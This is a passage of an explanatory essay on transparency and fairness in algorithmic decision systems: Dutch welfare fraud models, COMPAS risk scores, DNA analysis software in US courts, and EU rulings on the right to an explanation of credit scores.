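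The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page of charts showing how common each value was. When the reporters looked at the page's code, they found the real records used to make the charts, with one row per person.

The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but hundreds of details about someone's life can be enough for an acquaintance to recognise them. Rotterdam acknowledged that this "should not have happened", reported the disclosure to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. The reporters moved it to secure storage, consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to keep it until they had published. The city had a good reason for refusing to share the data, and its mistake supports that reason. The mistake also improved the audit, because the reporters could now run the model on real people as well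 as invented ones. Feathers (2023) remarks in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam, even leaving the accident aside.

### Which traits raised a score

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree put a person through up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a number at the end. The model combined the 500 numbers into the score.

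The reporters tested every variable in two ways. First they compared the groups as they stood in the data, for example by checking whether women were more likely than men to be among the 10% with the highest scores. But women and men in the data also differed in other respects, such as age. So the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left all other entries alone, and scored both. In symbols, the second test checks whether

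P(high risk | woman, C) = P(high risk | man, C)

where C stands for everything else the model knows about the person.

| Comparison | How much more likely to be in the high-risk group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| People with money problems and people without | more than 2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
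| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

Age affected the score more than any other input. Changing only a person's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880, so the evidence for this pattern was some of the weakest in the model. The inputs also included caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on people's appearance.

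Language was the most legally problematic trait. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam later agreed that its Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

The model's benefit was modest. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the evaluation refers to the success rate of investigations, the model would have found breaches in about 32% of the people investigated. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing".

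With access to the model, the reporters established which traits raised a score, but they could not establish whether the model was wrong more often about women or migrants than about other people. They would have needed to know which people in the data had actually broken the rules, and the city also withheld this on privacy grounds. Some groups may have broken the rules more often, or earlier investigators may have looked harder at them. The tests also used training data in which an unusually high share of people, about half, had a recorded breach, so the exact ratios might have been different among all 30,000 recipients.

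Rotterdam could have done much of this testing itself. Its code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed it had never used the script but said other internal checks had found bias.

### Would disclosure let people cheat?

Agencies that look for fraud also argue for secrecy because people who know what a system looks for will learn to avoid it. Rotterdam cited privacy when it withheld its data, but other Dutch cities have cited this risk. Bagchi reports that Utrecht left the details of its methods out of its assessment of property enforcement because landlords might find other ways to continue their abuses. Bagchi accepts that such secrecy is sometimes justified, but found that cities also use the argument as an excuse, without explaining how openness would weaken enforcement.

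The argument is strongest when a person can easily change what the system measures while continuing the offence. A landlord who learns that inspectors look for one kind of advertisement can use another. But a welfare recipient can't become older or change her native language to lower her score, and those were the kinds of traits that mattered most in Rotterdam. Some changes would even be welcome, since applicants who learn that incomplete forms lead to investigations may fill in their forms properly.

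A city could therefore publish the list of inputs and keep a few details secret, such as the exact cutoff or a check for hidden assets. Disclosure also becomes less risky once a system is out of use. Rotterdam released its model more than a year after it stopped using it, but declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. As with trade secrets, the argument for secrecy is much weaker against a confidential audit than against publication.

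### Rotterdam since 2021

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their findings. According to the WIRED article, government-backed auditors had found that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

The city then began work on a replacement and selected people for review at random in the meantime. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) describes the plan. The city would train the new model only on investigations of people it had chosen at random, so that the model would not reproduce earlier choices about whom to suspect. The model would also use a technique that let staff explain an individual's score. Random selection addresses bias in who gets investigated, but not in how investigators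 judge what they find. The city hoped to start using the model in 2023. The assessment covered only the model's development, and the city had to write another before using it, so the document does not show that the city ever used the replacement.

Rotterdam's Court of Audit severely criticised the city's algorithms in 2021, but its 2024 report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*. In April 2025 officials presented a framework of political values for the use of algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) gives the background), and in October they proposed changes to the city's rules on AI. Outsiders still see only part of what the city uses. Bagchi counted 18 Rotterdam algorithms in the national register, while the Court of Audit had identified at least 60 that were highly advanced and possibly risky.

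### Amsterdam's preparations

Amsterdam took far more care with its model, Smart Check, which was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers and send doubtful ones to investigators. More than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which first appeared in MIT Technology Review. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

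The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers would see a yes or no and the main reasons for it, but not the score, because the developers feared that a low score would make them careless.

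The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security scan. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But the data protection assessment based the model's legality on a general duty to check welfare claims, and noted that the law described this duty only in outline. Bagchi points out that the documents also recorded that 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete, which suggests that a better form might have helped more than a model.

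The strongest objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but they still opposed the project. The city went ahead with the experiment even though they wrote in March 2022 that it should stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

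### Four measures of unfairness

In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

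How unfair the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
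| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures but better on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

Equalising the city's chosen measure, wrongful flags per 100 applicants, would still have left non-Dutch people with sound applications more likely to be flagged than Dutch people with sound applications. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate. If both groups had received 14 wrongful flags per 100 applicants, a Dutch person with a sound application would have had a 26% chance of a flag (14 ÷ 53), and a non-Dutch person a 35% chance (14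 ÷ 40). When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model can't be fair on every measure. The difference may itself reflect past prejudice, because city staff had decided which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that those decisions were partly subjective.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards the two groups had nearly equal shares of wrongful flags. But the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city had not checked, widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for one trait could fail to correct for combinations of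 traits, such as being both a migrant and a woman.

The reporters could check these results because Amsterdam gave them the model promptly and ran their tests on its own computers, returning only totals for each group. This protected applicants' records, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

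### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the people it flagged. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

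The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cutoff could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction had balanced the errors among past applicants but not among the people who applied in 2023, and no assessment or test on old records could have ruled that out.

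It is also not certain that the model's own bias had changed direction. City staff decided which flags were wrong, and caseworkers had earlier shown a similar bias against women and Dutch applicants. Chance may have contributed too. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean about 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

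Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But more testing would have meant more needless investigations of real applicants, and the city couldn't say with confidence that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

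The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Its entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The city reached those conclusions before the pilot, and the entry does not mention what happened afterwards.

Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

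## Secret software in American criminal courts

Rotterdam and Amsterdam let journalists test their welfare models. In American criminal cases, software owners have often refused similar access even to defendants whose liberty was at stake, usually citing commercial secrecy.

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now equivant), predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Outsiders have audited it without seeing its full formula. The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), developed by New York City's crime lab, calculated how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. The lab kept the code secret for five years, until a judge ordered the lab to show it to the defence in one case.

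### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire and their criminal records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against black people. Its article *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, told reporters that the formula included education and employment but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

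The main test in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the predictions with what people later did, so it didn't require the formula. The reporters used Florida's strong public records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and birth date to county criminal records. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had enough information to compare prediction and outcome for 7,214 people.

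| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate: higher scores among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low scores among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: rearrests among those with higher scores | 63% | 59% |

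Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

The reporters checked a sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a larger problem in how the reporters had built the dataset, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But this hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Having too many reoffenders in the data does not by itself change the share of non-reoffenders with high scores, but it does inflate the predictive values in the last row.

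### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe based its defence on that last row. A higher score meant about the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias and called ProPublica's statistics faulty. ProPublica replied that scores that might look fair to the judges using them looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

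The two sides were measuring different things, and faced the same conflict as Amsterdam: an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both measures when the groups' underlying rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict in a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the prevalence, or base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.

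Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 in group A and 400 in group B will reoffend. A tool misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In group A, the tool correctly flags 300 people. If they are 60% of all those flagged, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.
- In group B, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who will not reoffend, so the rate is 27%.

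Group B's false positive rate could rise to 40% with the same predictive value, but only if the tool caught 90% of that group's reoffenders while still catching 60% of group A's. The two groups would then have unequal false negative rates. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Some critics argued that ProPublica had set the cutoff for higher risk too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a higher cutoff.

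Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. Ideally, a given score would mean the same probability of reoffending in both groups, and the average score would be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The result also applies to estimates by human judges.

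Unequal error rates therefore do not prove that Northpointe built COMPAS badly or used race in it, but they can still harm people. If every defendant with a higher score got 24 months in prison and every other defendant got 12, ProPublica's false positive rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants. A court could reduce this gap by using different cutoffs for each race, but the same score would then have different consequences depending on race, which raises other legal problems.

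The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. A score can then predict arrests equally well for both groups while exaggerating how much crime black defendants commit.

### State v. Loomis

Two months after ProPublica published its findings, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether a judge could consider a COMPAS score that the defendant had no way to check. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing rated him high-risk on all three COMPAS scales. The trial judge refused probation,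 citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis wanted to see how COMPAS weighed each factor and calculated the scores, but Northpointe treated this information as a trade secret. He argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody could verify a score from a bar chart.

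The court ruled against Loomis without dissent. It reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The trial judge had seen the same report as Loomis and later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

This doesn't fully answer Loomis's objection, because correct answers can still produce a wrong score if the formula is faulty. Finding a wrong answer may not help either. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole and then found an error in his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score.

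The lawyers in Loomis's case disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it counted as a risk factor, while the state believed COMPAS compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

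The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. A score may inform a decision about whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but cannot determine it. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

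- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
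- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious, but no way to work out how wrong a particular score might be. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett's observation that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

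### Guessing at the formula

ProPublica also used a statistical model to estimate that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later behaviour. This claim was harder to support without the formula because it depended on separating the effects of race and age, and black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger.

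Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence, problems with education and work, and past failures to follow court orders raise it. If that description were exact, each extra year of age would change the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by finding the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests. These scores formed a curve rather than a straight line when plotted against age. The lowest general scores fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that.

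The researchers subtracted this estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score. Their predictions were almost as accurate without race as with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica had gone wrong by assuming a straight-line effect of age.

The published results show that ProPublica's model divided people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so that description of it is not quite right. But these groups are broad enough to treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so some of the effect of age could still have appeared as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues were also missing data, including the answers to all 22 questions about education, work and substance abuse that feed into the scores. They acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their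 reconstruction.

The error rates in ProPublica's table do not depend on any guess about the formula. Rudin and colleagues object to them instead because a model using only age would look just as unfair by that measure.

Northpointe's staff replied that the equation in the guide was an "informal description" that left out how the company transformed the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that their guess about age was probably correct. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. A new analysis using arrests produced a somewhat clearer pattern. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* corrected researchers who had written that COMPAS uses 137 inputs to predict risk. Most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not affect the risk score. An auditor with the formula could have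 caught these mistakes before publishing.

Northpointe also argued that every agency using its tools already had full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Defendants don't have that access. The commercial case for secrecy is not especially strong either, since Rudin and colleagues cite several studies in which simple, public models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending about as well as complicated ones. By 2020 the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

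### New York's DNA software

DNA on a gun may come from several people, and a test may miss some of it or pick up stray fragments. FST compared two explanations of the resulting data, E. Under the prosecution's hypothesis, Hp, the suspect contributed DNA to the sample. Under the defence's, Hd, the suspect did not. The program calculated a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp)/Pr(E | Hd)

A ratio of 100 means that the data are 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed, not that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty. FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 locations in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios.

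The lab validated FST on 439 DNA mixtures from two or three known contributors, and a state commission approved the program on that basis. The lab started using it in April 2011 but soon discovered a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. The lab resumed using FST in casework that summer after what it called a "performance check". It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the commission about the change, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

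For years the lab refused to give defence lawyers the code, saying it was proprietary, although the lab was a public agency. That changed with the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for gun possession. Police had found two guns hidden in socks in the apartment where Johnson was staying, and FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni found in July 2016 that the source code was relevant to whether the evidence was admissible. She ordered the lab to give it to the defence under a protective order, which barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it.

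Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that the lab had never disclosed. The function removed a locus from the calculation whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants observed there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. This was apparently a workaround for errors that pushed some totals above 100%.

Deleting a locus can change the result greatly because FST multiplied the ratios for each locus. Suppose 14 loci together give a ratio of 50, and the fifteenth gives 0.01 because the suspect's DNA fits poorly there. The full result is 0.5, which slightly favours the defence. Without the fifteenth locus it is 50, which the lab would have described as "moderate" support for the prosecution.

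Adams concluded that the program's correctness "should be seriously questioned". The lab dismissed the criticisms as cosmetic and stood by its science. ProPublica filed a motion to lift the protective order, which the lab did not oppose, and Caproni lifted the order in October 2017. ProPublica then put the code online.

Publication let researchers measure the function's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams and two public defenders, ran FST on the lab's own validation samples with the function on and off. The function deleted data from 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%). The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them, and reported that the function skewed results towards wrongly including such people.

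The effect on the final results was small and went in both directions. In 28,000 comparisons, the detailed results contain 23 false inclusions with the function and 23 without it, although not always for the same people. But the number with at least moderate support for the prosecution rose from five to nine. This shows that the lab changed individual results without telling the courts, and that a defendant whose result had changed could not have known. It doesn't establish that FST sent innocent people to prison.

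By the time the code was public, the lab had used FST in about 1,350 cases and had replaced it at the start of 2017. Mark Dwyer, a state judge in Brooklyn, excluded FST evidence from two cases in 2014 and two more in October 2017, but almost all other judges admitted it. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* reports that a former member of the state commission acknowledged he had been wrong to approve the lab's disputed DNA methods.

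### TrueAllele and New Jersey v. Pickett

TrueAllele does much the same job as FST, but it is a commercial product made by Cybergenetics. In *New Jersey v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case, a state appeals court ruled that the defence could examine TrueAllele's source code under a protective order before a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough to use. The ruling also covered development records such as bug reports and change logs. It gives access only to defendants who show a specific need for the material.

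The terms of access mattered almost as much as the right to it. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the defence experts could at first take notes only with pen and paper, and had to press for an electronic copy that they could run and test. An expert can find a suspicious function by reading the code, but usually needs to run the program to learn how much the function changes the results, as Matthews and colleagues did with FST.

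*Pickett* and *Loomis* do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different stages of a case. Pickett's lawyers were challenging evidence before trial, when the prosecution had to show that its method was reliable. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the Wisconsin court noted that the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. This distinction is rather unsatisfying for a defendant, since a long sentence can depend on a score that would have faced much closer scrutiny at trial.

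### Should trade secrets be privileged?

A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a court, as a lawyer can with a client's confidences. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that trade secrets should have no such privilege in criminal cases. She considered the privilege harmful to defendants and unnecessary, because a defendant is seldom a business rival and a judge can order the defence to keep the information confidential.

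Developers reply that the way to test a program is to run it on samples with known answers. Cybergenetics has long argued that such validation studies, rather than the source code, show whether TrueAllele works. This argument has some merit, because few lawyers or judges could find an error in thousands of lines of code, and clean code can still implement a bad statistical model.

Validation covers only the version tested and the kinds of samples included. The lab rewrote part of FST after the program had passed its validation study, and the unannounced function became known only when an outsider read the code. Matthews and colleagues add that developers usually run the validation studies themselves and have more incentive to show that a program works than to look for ways to break it. They propose that public labs favour suppliers that disclose their bug records and testing plans, and that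 contracts not forbid outsiders from testing software or publishing the results.

Developers also worry that protective orders will not hold. FST's code was online 15 months after Caproni ordered the lab to hand it over, but nobody on the defence side had leaked it. The judge had lifted the protective order after the lab retired the program and chose not to object. A company still selling its software would have much stronger grounds for keeping an order in place. Such orders also disadvantage other defendants. Until October 2017, Adams could not explain his full findings to lawyers in the other FST cases.

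### The law in 2025 and 2026

American law still has no general rule on secret software in criminal cases. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin decision stands but does not bind other states. Caproni's order does not bind other judges. In 2015, a California appeals court let Cybergenetics withhold TrueAllele's code from a murder defendant, and a New Jersey court later reached the opposite result. Idaho went further than any of these courts in 2019 by barring makers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for information. In Europe, a court can weigh a company's secrets against a person's right to an explanation.

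The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a federal bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024, would have stopped companies from using trade secrecy to withhold forensic software from defendants. It would also have directed the standards institute NIST to develop testing standards. None of the three versions became law.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. The rule would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would probably change little for the software described here, because prosecutors normally present DNA results through an expert, and the federal rules of evidence, like Wisconsin's, do not apply at sentencing.

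## The right to an explanation of a credit score in Europe

In the European Union, a company that uses an automated system to refuse someone credit must explain how it used that person's data, and cannot avoid this just by calling its formula a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, set out both rules in 2025 in a case about a mobile phone contract. Eric Loomis had no comparable right when he challenged his COMPAS scores in Wisconsin. The European right does not normally cover the formula itself, however, and people have little chance of checking whether the explanation is true.

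### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments to other companies. CK wanted to know how D&B had reached its assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information.

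D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the company had told CK it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain her score. It had also sent her information showing that she had very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. D&B's actual profiling had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

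The 2019 judgment became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
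- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had given CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as the limits of an age band.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation. The list would have involved other people's data as well as D&B's formula.

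In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how detailed an explanation has to be, and whether it must allow the person to challenge the decision and check that the explanation is accurate. It also asked what should happen when an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### The SCHUFA ruling

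The CJEU put CK's case on hold until it had decided an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The SCHUFA case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

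This rule doesn't clearly cover credit agencies. An agency could argue that it decides nothing, because the bank or phone company turns the customer away. The phone company could tell the customer that the score was too low, but might not know how the agency had calculated it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily, as the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The agency must then comply with Article 22 of the GDPR itself. Applicants still cannot see how much weight the lender gave the score, a problem that also arises under New York's hiring law.

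### What the company must explain

In February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The right is mainly meant to let them contest the decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

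Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement, because most people could not understand either. D&B therefore did not have to give CK everything on the expert's list. But the CJEU also held that a company must explain even a complicated system. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. D&B also had to explain why its actual profiling had led to a different result from the one it sent CK.

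A company can still claim that part of an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. This resembles the protective orders in American criminal cases, except that CK and her lawyer might never see the formula.

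Austrian law did not allow for weighing a person's right of access against trade secrets. As a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or of anyone else. Even a person with a very strong need for an explanation would normally have been denied one to protect a secret of little value. The GDPR lets trade secrets limit access, but its preamble states that the result should not be a refusal to provide all information. National laws can restrict the right only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and preserves the essence of the right. The CJEU held that a country cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

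The ruling gave CK less help in checking D&B's explanation. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation has to be true, but the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores or give CK another way to test it herself. Only the authority or a court can compare the explanation with the real calculation, and the Vienna court had needed an expert just to decide what D&B should disclose. The case then went back to that court, more than five years after CK had won her final judgment.

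### A counterfactual explanation

Suppose a credit agency uses this formula, with a pass mark of 450:

score = 300 + 2 × months at address + 0.05 × monthly income − 80 × missed payments

An applicant has lived at her address for 20 months, earns €2,400 a month and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 40 + 120 − 80 = 380, so she fails by 70 points. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 460 and passed.

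Telling her this is a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change in her data that would have changed the result, without describing the formula. The CJEU did not use the term, but this is the kind of information that it allowed the Vienna court to accept. There are usually several such changes:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 460 |
| 35 more months at the address | 450 |
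| €1,400 more income a month | 450 |
| 15 more months at the address and €800 more income a month | 450 |

If the missed payment was a bill the applicant had disputed, she can ask the agency to correct its record. If the record is right, she can work towards the other changes, although 35 months is a long time to wait for a phone.

It also matters which reasons the agency gives. Suppose another applicant lost 80 points for a missed payment and 75 for her postcode, and fell 70 points short of passing. Removing either deduction would have let her pass. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be accurate, but she would not learn from it that she might have a discrimination claim.

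### How explanations can reveal a formula

The more exact an explanation is, the more it reveals about the model. Suppose the agency tells the first applicant that she needed either 35 more months at her address or €1,400 more income. Both changes add the same number of points, so a month at the address must be worth as much as €40 of income. If the letter also gives her score and the pass mark, she can calculate the two weights:

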